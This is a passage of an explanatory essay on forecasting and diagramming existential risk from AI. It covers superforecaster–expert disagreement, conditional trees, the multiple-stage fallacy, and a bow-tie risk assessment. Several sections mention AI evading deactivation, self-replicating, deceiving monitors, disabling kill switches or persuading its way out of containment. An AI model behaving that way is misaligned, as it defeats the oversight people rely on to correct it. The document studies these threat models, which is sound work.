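| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If evaluators found the capabilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly any more. If evaluators found nothing, Yael would become less worried and the gap would narrow. Blake puts the chance of finding the capabilities at 15% and Yael puts it at 31.5%, which Rosenberg and colleagues combine into a single probability of about 22.2%. The gap would be 30.3 points if the capabilities were found and 19.2 if they weren't, so the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. Learning the answer should therefore bring the two about one point closer on average. Rosenberg and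 colleagues give the reduction as 5.35% because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

The reduction is small because, as Dorst pointed out, people can't rationally predict which way their own opinion will move. If Blake and Yael gave the event the same probability, neither forecast would move on average from that shared point of view, and the expected gap would remain 22.7 points as long as Yael stayed more worried than Blake. The gap shrinks by a point only because the combined probability is lower than Yael's, which makes the outcome more likely to reassure her than she expects.

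A crux can therefore close the gap in this sense only if people would bet on it differently. Flint, another sceptic, gives the evaluators' finding a 1% chance, while Riley, who is concerned, gives it 55%. Answering the same question should remove 23% of their disagreement. A facilitator should look for near-term events about which the two sides make different predictions, but these may be scarce. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction.

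Answering some informative questions would increase disagreement. The median pair for the question about alignment researchers were Riley and a sceptic called Claire, who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.0000001%. If the researchers halved their estimates, Riley's forecast would fall from 30% to 15%; if they didn't, it would rise to about 34%, and Claire's would stay the same in either case. Since both think the researchers are unlikely to halve their estimates, they should expect their disagreement to be about 10% larger after 2030 than it is now.

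Participants considered only one event at a time, so Rosenberg and colleagues can't say how far anyone would move if several surprising things happened together. The effects of separate events don't simply add up, because the events can be related. An AI that can write and deploy better AI software without permission is probably also good at evading deactivation, so someone who has learned about one ability should be less surprised by the other. A Bayesian network could represent such connections, and this is the clearest way a diagram could have added to the project. Rosenberg and colleagues leave it for future research.

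A shared diagram would need reliable answers. The organisers asked one question twice, about whether AI would cause two escalating disasters by 2030. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe after such disasters was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. The second figure was lower than many of them forecast without any disasters. One participant gave 90% and another 6%. Participants also misjudged what would change their minds. Many in the concerned group expected particular policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because governments and the public were paying more attention.

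### Two ways to build the same argument

The groups also disagreed about the structure of the problem. A concerned participant called Teshi observed that sceptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for humanity to survive.

Suppose someone thinks that extinction requires five steps and gives each a 50% chance, given the ones before it. The probability of extinction is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Someone else thinks that survival requires five steps and gives each of those a 50% chance, so their probability of extinction is about 97%. Both people multiply correctly, but they disagree about whether a failed step leads to survival or extinction. If a facilitator gave them a chain of premises ending in extinction, the second person would have nowhere to record the main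 reason for their view.

Participants might also disagree about what effect an event would have. The one question that looked beyond 2030 asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%. People within each group disagreed about what such growth would mean. Among the concerned participants, six would become less worried about catastrophe and five more worried. Among the sceptics, two would become less worried, five more worried, and four wouldn't change their forecasts. Some participants thought growth on that scale would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought an AI capable of producing it would be dangerous.

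Turning these answers into the plus and minus signs of a causal loop diagram would be a mistake. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants treated an event as a clue to what sort of world they would be living in, without trying to isolate its effects. A strict new law might reduce the danger from AI, for example, but its passage might also be a sign that something had frightened legislators. An official who read such answers as causal claims could reject a law that works.

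These differences reflected a dispute about what counts as good evidence. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of large animals when humans arrived. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that concerned people have to rely on theory because they are predicting a break with history. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign.

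The reply has some merit, but those records come from shorter-term questions. In the forecasting competition that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question was open for 214 days. Nobody has shown that superforecasters or AI safety researchers are accurate about events several decades away.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups came much closer to agreeing when the organisers extended the period and broadened the definition of disaster. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a set of bad outcomes caused by AI, including human extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

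| When one of these outcomes first happens | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The rows don't add up exactly because they are medians.)

Both groups also expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Sceptics expected some important tasks to still require people, and thought that machines would acquire physical skills slowly. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, while the concerned group gave a 4%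 chance.

The similar totals of 30% and 40% show less agreement than they seem to. Much of the sceptics' figure for this century comes from the broader definition, since they put the probability of existential catastrophe itself at only about 0.1%. Timing also matters, because someone who expects most of the danger after 2200, rather than by 2100, has a good reason to spend money on other problems first.

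But the sceptics still took the risk seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance as to a 25% chance that AI will kill 60% of humanity, since both are far too high. If enough people on both sides thought like this, they could support the same precautions without settling their dispute. The project didn't test this, because the organisers asked the groups to find cruxes, not to negotiate a policy.

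### Better questions from interviews

Perhaps the groups moved so little because they hadn't found the right questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a more systematic way to look for them. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network that shows how a person's probability of a distant outcome depends on which earlier events happen. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person for events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that person's probability that AI would cause human extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 people left) by 2100.

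The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with ten that had attracted the most users on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular questions. Among questions about events by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). If the two kinds of question were equally informative, a difference at least that large would arise by chance in about one in forty such comparisons. For events between 2050 and 2070, the interview questions were eleven times as informative on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

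The best question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. It was worth 6.3% as much as perfect information. Another, worth 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take basic freedoms away from many people by 2030, for instance by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from participating in a national election. The best of the popular questions was worth less than 0.3%.

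The ten popular questions were a weak comparison. People on forecasting websites choose questions that interest them in their own right, and nobody had selected these ten for what they reveal about extinction, whereas the 13 from the interviews had already been screened. All the scores depend on eight people's guesses about how they would react to events years away, and the concerned group's answers about escalating disasters show how unstable such guesses can be. The method is also expensive. McCaslin and colleagues suggest holding shorter interviews, with one or two questions each, and using language models for some of the work.

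The larger problem for a group that wants to agree is that McCaslin and colleagues measured how informative each question was to individuals. They didn't bring the interviewees together or measure whether the trees made their views more alike, and an informative question can divide people, as happened with Riley and Claire. They also found signs of the split seen in the adversarial collaboration, with superforecasters tending to value questions about concrete harms and experts giving more weight to whether anyone had succeeded in aligning advanced AI. The sample was too small to be confident about this difference.

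The interviews were still a good way to find out what belongs in a diagram. About 20% of the topics in the interview questions concerned alignment and another 20% concerned harm from AI, compared with 12% and 7% on the forecasting websites. A diagram of AI risk based on the most popular public questions would underrepresent both.

### An audience that did change its mind

A single evening event had a larger effect on a different group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that training on human writing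 might make language models easier to align. Audience questions followed.

About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely without interference. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That 20-point increase in the median exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range as its value, so the median rose 20 points by moving from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The size of the shift depended heavily on how much people already knew about the subject.

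| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One person had heard nothing about the arguments before.)

The experts' figure comes from two people who lowered their estimates, so it shows little about experts in general. There was no comparison group, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers. People who have just heard an author warn of extinction may also feel some pressure to report more worry, even in an anonymous poll. A persuasive sceptic might have made the same audience less worried.

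The talk doesn't seem to have brought people's estimates closer together, either. Beforehand, people who knew a lot about the subject and people who knew little gave similar estimates. Afterwards, those who had known little gave higher estimates than those who had known a lot, although both groups had heard the same arguments. The confidence of those who had known little also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale.

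This may help explain why the participants in the adversarial collaboration changed their minds so little. Many had thought about AI risk for years, and the sceptics had already defended their forecasts in the 2022 tournament. If officials react like the Harvard newcomers, the first explanation of AI risk they encounter could affect them much more than a later one, and whoever draws the first diagram they see would have considerable influence.

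The audience agreed much more about priorities than about probabilities. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, although 43% put the risk below 40%. Afterwards, 96% agreed. They were endorsing the abstract wording of the May 2023 public statement, which people can do without agreeing on probabilities or policy.

### Whose forecasts have proved right so far?

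It is too early to check the main estimates from the Harvard audience and the 22 forecasters, but some shorter-range forecasts can be checked. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Kestin and Soares cite research from 2025 in which AI systems performed well enough to win gold. Both groups predicted too late a date, and the superforecasters were further off.

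This counts slightly in the experts' favour. It concerns only one question, and someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve without underestimating how dangerous it will be. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a group's accuracy about 2030 should count towards its credibility about 2100.

The question about evaluators will be a more relevant test. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that, by the end of 2030, evaluators would find AI able to replicate itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation, while the median member of the concerned group gave 25%. Such a finding would favour the concerned group's forecast by 25 to 1, but if evaluators don't find this by then, the result will favour the sceptics' forecast by only 99 to 75, or about 1.3 to 1, because the concerned group also thought the finding was unlikely.

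## How do diagrams and their numbers mislead?

Leaving out a branch of a diagram, or splitting one in two, can change the probabilities people give, even when they know the subject well. People can also read too much into an arrow or a decimal place.

### Missing branches

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, found that people judging a fault tree for a car that fails to start were quite insensitive to what the tree left out. In one test, mechanics estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each main branch. Other mechanics saw a tree without three of those branches. They should have added all the cases from those branches to the box for other problems, but they increased that box by only half the required amount.

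As an invented example, suppose mechanics with the full tree put 40 failures under the three branches that the shorter tree omits and 10 under other problems. People with the shorter tree should put 50 under other problems, but if they make only half the correction, they put 30 there. They spread the remaining 20 failures over the branches they can see, which then look more important than they are. A funder with an incomplete diagram of AI risk could make the same mistake and spend too much on the causes in the diagram.

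Something must be wrong with a car that won't start, so a missing branch changes only how people divide up the blame. When people are estimating whether a catastrophe will happen at all, a missing branch also lowers the total. If a diagram shows one route to catastrophe with a probability of 5%, and its author has left out an independent route with a probability of 3%, the total risk is

1 − 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.0785, or about 7.9%

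Someone who took the 5% for the whole risk would miss more than a third of it.

The route a diagram leaves out can also be more likely than the one it shows. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five probabilities and estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or permanently disempower everyone. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out in a reply that this chain excludes people who deliberately use AI to do something terrible. The blogger had discussed that danger separately and given it 8%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 10.4%, four times the chain's figure. Harms also lists routes that neither number covers well, such as a gradual loss of human influence, or a single rogue AI that holds humanity hostage while most other AIs behave well.

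In the later version of his report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe before 2070 even if some of the premises are false.

The mechanics' diagram had a box for "other causes" and they still underestimated it, so adding one is not enough. A facilitator could ask people to list possible routes before they see the diagram, then compare their lists with it. The diagram's title could also name the routes it covers, so that people don't quote the result as "the risk from AI".

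### Do long chains make catastrophe look unlikely?

If a conclusion requires six steps, and each has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the conclusion has a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26%. But people are reluctant to assign probabilities much above 80% to anything controversial, so an author can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy. Harms quotes his account of three causes. People don't change their minds enough when they assume the earlier steps have happened. They neglect other routes to the same outcome. They tend to choose middling probabilities, whatever the question.

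Nate Soares objects in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%, so the total for n steps will be near 1 in 2ⁿ, or about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith gives six-premise and three-premise versions of his argument, and his answer of about 5% lies between these two figures. Soares worries that the 5% mostly reflects the method.

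Carlsmith got about 5% from both versions, though. If he had simply put every step near 50%, the shorter version would have given a total eight times as high. The match is only weak evidence in his favour, because he writes that he tried to make his probabilities consistent. Soares's total changed with the number of steps. He got 77% from the three-premise version and about 69% when he quickly filled in all six, and he thinks the real risk is higher than either.

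The more important part of the objection is that getting through the early steps is evidence about the later ones. Soares's example of the fallacy is the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination, which split the contest into stages. Here is an invented version. A candidate has to clear six hurdles. There is a 30% chance that he is a strong campaigner, who would clear each hurdle with probability 0.95, and a 70% chance that he is a weak one, who would clear each with probability 0.3. His chance at the first hurdle is

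0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.495

An analyst who uses 49.5% for all six hurdles gets 0.495⁶, or 1.5%. But a candidate who has cleared one hurdle is more likely to be strong, so his chance at the second is 67%. His chances at the remaining four are 83%, 91%, 94% and 95%, and his chance of clearing all six is 22%. The analyst multiplied correctly but used the wrong conditional probabilities, which made the result about fifteen times too low.

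In the extreme case, two premises are always true or false together. If each has a probability of 50%, the probability that both are true is 50%, not the 25% you get by multiplying them.

### Carlsmith's reply, and a way to check a chain

Carlsmith accepts part of the objection. He warns in his report that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the total probability. In his replies to Soares, he also says he is considering raising his fifth probability, because the situations in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may mostly be the ones in which it goes on to disempower everyone.

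But Carlsmith thinks some conclusions do require many things to happen. One example he gives is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He thinks multiplying the events' probabilities is the right way to judge such a prediction. If several premises depend on a common cause, such as whether a candidate is a good campaigner, he would make that cause a premise. He sees no obvious common cause behind how easy alignment is, how soon advanced AI arrives and how well society responds. He also doubts that the scenarios his premises leave out account for more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If he is right, including them would at most double his estimate.

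Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar defence, saying that he conditioned each step on the earlier ones and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Harms replies that intending to condition on the earlier steps doesn't guarantee success. Bentham's Bulldog had also appealed to the general uncertainty of each step, which is hard to combine with imagining a particular world where all the earlier steps have already gone wrong.

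Harms gives an example where the same habit exaggerates the danger. Suppose someone divides the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a safe-sounding 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each. The probability of surviving all hundred is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the risk appears to be 63%. But nobody has a separate reason to choose 99% rather than 99.9% for the year 2093, and using 99.9% for every year would put the risk under 10%.

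The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust an overall probability that comes only from multiplying the steps, but not a reason to stop multiplying them. A facilitator can check the result by asking people for their overall probability before showing them the steps. If someone says 20% and their steps multiply to 3%, they should work out which answer they believe and why. The facilitator can also describe a world in which all the earlier steps have happened and ask how likely the last one is, before asking about the others.

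Another check is to write a chain for survival as well as one for catastrophe. Soares sketches one in which humanity reaches 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers approach it seriously and competently. Someone might give these conditions 50%, 75% and 60% (not Soares's own estimates), for a 22.5% chance of survival. Anyone who accepted both this chain and Carlsmith's 5% would have to believe that most catastrophes happen by routes outside Carlsmith's premises, or change some of the numbers. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration tended to build their chains in these opposite ways, and they could have tried each other's method.

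### Do long lists make it look likely?

An author can also make a conclusion look likely by listing many routes to it, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues. Many people would think 5% a cautious figure for a remote possibility. If someone gives 5% to each of ten independent routes, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the right figure for each route was 1%, that chance should have been under 10%.

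The way an author divides the routes can affect people's judgement too. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in 1994 that people usually give an event a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately. In one of their studies, people put the probability that a death was from natural causes at 58% on average. When people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their average figures added up to 73%. Naming a cause brings to mind cases that people overlook when they consider the whole category.

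*Fault Trees* reports that people considered a branch of a fault tree more important when they saw it as two separate branches. Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. Barrett and Baum put thirty boxes under a single branch, the failure to make an AI's goals safe, so those boxes may do little to exaggerate the importance of that failure. Presenting "faulty theory", "faulty implementation" and "sabotage" as three separate main branches could exaggerate it much more, without adding any information.

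Someone drawing a diagram could deliberately split a favourite cause into several branches to make it look important. To check whether splitting changes the estimates, a facilitator could show half the group a version with one branch for misuse and the other half a version that divides misuse into several. If the totals for misuse differ, part of the difference probably comes from how the diagram is drawn. The group could then discuss what people who saw the single branch had forgotten, and whether those who saw several had counted the same danger twice.

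### What people read into an arrow

An arrow can mark a cause, as in Meyer's diagrams, or only evidence, as in MTAIR. Someone who mistakes an evidence arrow for a causal one may choose a policy that doesn't work. Suppose careful AI companies report more incidents and have fewer disasters. An arrow from reporting to disasters would help predict which companies are dangerous. But an official who read it as causal might expect a reporting rule to make careless companies safer, when it would leave them just as careless. If a diagram needs both kinds of arrow, its author should draw them differently and explain the difference beside the diagram.

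The arrows in a diagram usually look equally strong, too, so someone who sees only the drawing can't tell when one effect is much larger than another. In the version of Ana's network that her critic preferred, two arrows point to serious harm. When deployment is wide, failed safeguards raise the probability of harm from 5% to 30%. When safeguards hold, wide deployment raises it only from 1% to 5%.

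Drawing thicker arrows for stronger effects solves only part of the problem, because an effect can depend on the state of another box. In the critic's tables, harm has a 30% probability after safeguards fail, whether or not deployment is wide. The arrow from deployment to harm would therefore have to be thick when safeguards hold and absent when they fail. A short label such as "1% to 5% if safeguards hold" would be more accurate than any thickness.

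A Bayesian network has no loops, so a reader may conclude that the world has none. Suppose that whenever one of two AI companies brings a release forward, the other brings its own forward by half as much. If the first company brings its release forward by one month, a diagram with a single arrow would show only a half-month change at its rival. But the first company responds by moving another quarter of a month, its rival responds to that, and so on. The first company ends up 1 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.33, months ahead of its original schedule.

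The omission matters more when the companies react more strongly. If each matches 90% of the other's change, the first company ends up 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3, months ahead, although the diagram still shows one month. A modeller can represent these reactions in a Bayesian network by giving each company a separate box for each period, with arrows running only forward in time, but this makes the diagram much bigger. For a discussion of competition between companies, a causal loop diagram may be a better place to start, even though it has no probabilities.

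### Where does an interval of 11.3% to 14.4% come from?

A risk assessment published in June 2026 put the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. That interval is narrow for a subject on which experts' estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

The assessment uses a bow-tie diagram, which has an unwanted event in the middle, a fault tree of its causes on the left and a tree of its consequences on the right. On the left are six threats, including self-improvement, deception and misuse. Each threat has two or three barriers, and humans lose control only if all the barriers to some threat fail. For deceptive AI, the most likely value is 0.20 for the threat itself. The values for the failure of its barriers are 0.6 for training the AI to accept correction, 0.5 for monitoring it and 0.45 for alignment techniques.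 The probability of losing control this way is

0.20 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.027, or 2.7%

The same calculation for all six threats gives a total of about 12.4%. To get an interval, the assessment gave each of the 23 inputs a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 1,000 samples.

The interval is narrow largely because the simulation draws each input separately. A high value for one usually offsets a low value for another, so the total seldom moves far. Real errors may not cancel like this, because someone who is too optimistic about monitoring may also be too optimistic about containment and international rules. The total is about 4% with all 23 inputs at the bottom of their ranges and about 30% with all of them at the top. In the assessment's own sensitivity test, moving only the six threat probabilities together took the total from 8.2% to 17.9%, well outside the interval. Murray and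 colleagues reduced this problem in their ransomware model by drawing all the values in each sample from one expert.

The ranges are matters of judgement. The assessment's notes say that the ranges for several barriers had to be inferred because no source states them directly. The range for containment relies partly on accounts of a game in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to let it out. The assessment finds that its result fits experts' estimates, but this isn't an independent check because the assessment used several of the same sources to choose its inputs.

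The interval also assumes that the diagram's structure is correct. The assessment treats the barriers as independent, so for deception it multiplies their failure rates to get 13.5%. If anything able to defeat the strongest barrier would also defeat the others, all three would fail together 45% of the time. Under this assumption, and with the same most likely inputs, the total for the six threats is about 38%. Complete dependence is an extreme case, but a capable AI might well try to get past every barrier at once. The assessment acknowledges that assuming independence may underestimate the risk, but the published interval doesn't include this uncertainty, and running the simulation more times would smooth the curve without adding it.

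The assessment also reports an "expected severity" of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, and interprets this as a sign that the damage would be low to moderate if humans did lose control. But its formula multiplies the severity of each consequence by the probability of losing control, so the low figure includes the roughly 87% chance that humans keep control. Without that factor, the sum is about 14, which is above the scale's maximum because the formula adds up six consequences that can happen together. With the same inputs, a loss of control would have about a 23% chance of leading to human marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction. An official who read only the 1.85 would underestimate the damage the model implies if humans lost control.

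At least the inputs are public, unlike those of some official models, so anyone can repeat these calculations.

### When the structure leaves out the argument

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, explain why better numbers can't fix some models. In their example, Alice has pointed a rocket at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. If they test his argument with a model in which the Moon stands still, the rocket will always hit, however precisely they measure its speed. A model can be inaccurate in many ways and still be useful to Alice and Bob, but it has to include the Moon's motion.

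Kovarik and colleagues then work out what a model would need to test one argument for expecting extinction, that an extremely powerful AI with a slightly wrong goal would dismantle things people need to survive. The AI in the model would have to be able to change almost any part of its surroundings. Those surroundings would have to include any restrictions on the AI, because the argument claims that it could interfere with them. A model that includes all this may be too complicated for anyone to analyse rigorously. They conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, if it is real.

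The bow-tie assessment gives its "kill switch" a fixed probability of failure, which doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. Someone who worries mainly about an AI learning to disable kill switches would not find that process in the diagram. They could raise the probability from 0.6 to 0.9, but that would record their conclusion without testing their reason for it. Kovarik and colleagues' conditions concern only AI with unlimited power to pursue its goals, so a funder comparing ways to reduce ransomware can ignore them.

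A team that is unsure of its diagram's structure can build two or three versions and publish the result of each. For the bow-tie, the results might be 12% if barriers fail independently and 38% if they fail together. The team could also ask experts how likely each version is and calculate an average, as Barrett and Baum proposed for gates whose logic they doubted. It should still publish the separate results, because an average of 25% would hide why they differ. The versions can't cover structures nobody has thought of, so any interval should be published with its assumptions.

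### Would belief and plausibility be better than probability?

Even an honestly reported probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes that analysts report the strength of the evidence separately. He distinguishes randomness, such as which side of a die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the sides. He thinks that probability suits questions where the uncertainty comes mostly from randomness, and that uncertainty about existential risk from AI comes mostly from ignorance.

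In his example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. There are several reasonable answers to how strongly they should expect a star.

| Measure | Meaning | Value for a star |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Share of the evidence that supports a star | 1/6 |
| Plausibility | What remains after removing the evidence against a star | 4/6 |
| Ignorance | Gap between belief and plausibility | 3/6 |
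| Probability | Share of stars among the sides already seen | 1/3 |

An expert can describe a catastrophe in the same way, with three numbers that add up to 100%: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn converts these to a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. A probability of 25% could therefore come from an expert who thinks the evidence is complete and answers 25%, 75% and 0%. It could also come from one who thinks there is hardly any evidence and answers 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%.

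Lohn applies this to the starting forecasts in the adversarial collaboration. He shows that the two groups could have had the same belief in catastrophe:

- The sceptics' numbers might be 0.05% for catastrophe, 49.95% against it and 50% ignorance, which gives a probability of 0.1%.
- The concerned group's might be 0.05% for, 0.15% against and 99.8% ignorance, which gives 25%.

The groups would then agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much anyone knows. Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the participants these questions. Given the participants' stated reasons, he thinks it more likely that the groups also differed in belief.

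This could help Eva and Dan. If Dan says 2% because he has strong evidence that operators can shut AI systems down, Eva can examine that evidence. If he says 2% because he has seen no evidence either way and extraordinary events are usually rare, they should discuss his starting estimate.

One serious problem with the method is that combining several experts' views can give very different answers, depending on the rule used and on how an analyst interprets what the experts said. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the analyst treats the rest of each expert's view as ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the analyst treats the rest as belief that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% and another 3%. Lohn himself calls this variation an important shortcoming. He adds that experts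 have had less practice with these measures than with probabilities, and that they would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable".

High plausibility is also easy to misunderstand. In the example with 99.6% ignorance, the catastrophe is 99.7% plausible because there is almost no evidence against it. A minister given that figure without an explanation could easily mistake it for near-certainty. Lohn expects high plausibility might motivate stronger policies, but anything that nobody has studied is highly plausible by this measure.

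People also need probabilities to make decisions. Suppose a $1 ticket pays $2.50 if the die shows a star. On average, the ticket is worth buying if the probability of a star is above 40%. The buyer can't decide from a belief of 17% and a plausibility of 67% alone, and has to assume something about the unseen sides. If they resemble the ones already seen, the probability is 33% and the ticket isn't worth buying. If each has an even chance of being a star, the probability is 1/6 + 3/6 × 1/2, or 42%, and the ticket is worth buying. A government deciding whether to pay for a safeguard has to make a similar choice. If it gives a single probability, it at least commits to an answer that critics can challenge.

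In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith gives another reason to keep probabilities. He thinks they communicate his view better than a phrase such as "significant risk" and make productive disagreement easier. Probabilities also let people calculate with a Bayesian network and score forecasts once events have happened.

Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A facilitator could record the answers next to each number in a diagram without adopting the rules for combining them. Nobody has tested whether this would help people with different views of AI risk understand one another.

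### Do people believe something because it has a chart?

Some researchers worry that a diagram persuades people just by looking scientific. In a 2014 study, Aner Tal and Brian Wansink told people about a drug and showed some of them a simple graph that repeated the text. Of those who saw the graph, 97% thought the drug was effective, compared with 68% of those who read only the text. If this were typical, adding a chart could make almost any claim about AI more convincing.

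Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen failed to replicate this result in 2018 in four experiments with 623 people. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and was sometimes less so. The chart may have helped people understand the information slightly better. These experiments tested a simple chart about a drug, so a network with dozens of boxes might still impress people more. But there is little reason to assume that it does, and the experiments in which diagrams led people to make worse everyday decisions are a better reason for caution.

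The author of a diagram can also overestimate how clear it is. People find it hard to imagine how something looks to someone who knows less, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. In experiments published in 2019, Cindy Xiong, Lisanne van Weelden and Steven Franconeri told people a story that drew their attention to one pattern in a graph of opinion polls. The researchers then told the participants to set aside what they knew and predict what viewers who hadn't heard the story would notice. The participants still tended to expect those viewers to notice the same pattern.

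Ana could make this mistake with her network, because the arrow she left out on purpose is obvious to her but not to an official who has never discussed the subject. She could ask the official what would happen, according to the diagram, if safeguards worked perfectly and deployment was wide, rather than whether the diagram is clear. If the official thinks harm would still become more likely as deployment spread, Ana needs to write next to the diagram that, in her view, deployment is dangerous only when safeguards fail.

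## Have governments and funders used shared models to reach decisions?

Rival governments have used the same computer model in negotiations at least twice, on deep-sea mining and on acid rain. In both cases the model helped negotiators compare proposals, but most claims about how much it helped come from people who built it or took part in the talks. For AI, there seems to be no public record of a shared quantified model that changed a grant or led to a joint commitment.

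### Fees for mining the deep sea

From 1973 to 1982, governments negotiated a treaty on the law of the sea. One dispute was over how much companies should pay a new international authority to mine lumps of metal-rich rock on the deep seabed, outside any country's waters. According to *Getting to Yes*, a negotiation manual by Roger Fisher and William Ury, India proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site on behalf of developing countries, and the United States proposed none.

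A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built a computer simulation of a mining project that let users see how a proposed fee would affect the company's return. LitCharts' *Law of the Sea Conference*, a study guide to the manual, reports that both countries changed their positions after reviewing the model. In Fisher and Ury's account, the Indian delegate learned that companies could hardly afford such a large fee five years before they earned anything. The American delegates, who had relied on mining companies for information, learned that the companies could afford some initial fee.

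The timing of a payment can matter as much as its size. Suppose a company needs a return of 15% a year and pays a $60 million fee five years before production starts. By the time production starts, the fee has cost the company 60 × 1.15⁵, or about $121 million. If the authority values money at only 5% a year, the fee is worth 60 × 1.05⁵, or about $77 million, to the authority at that point. Both would be better off if the company instead paid $100 million when production started. Delegates who argued only about whether $60 million was too much would miss this deal.

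In *The computer as mediator*, Sebenius (1981) examined this negotiation and three others in which people used models. He found that a model could help opponents learn, communicate and discover deals that benefited both. It also let them save face, because a delegate could be "convinced" by an analysis without conceding anything to the other side.

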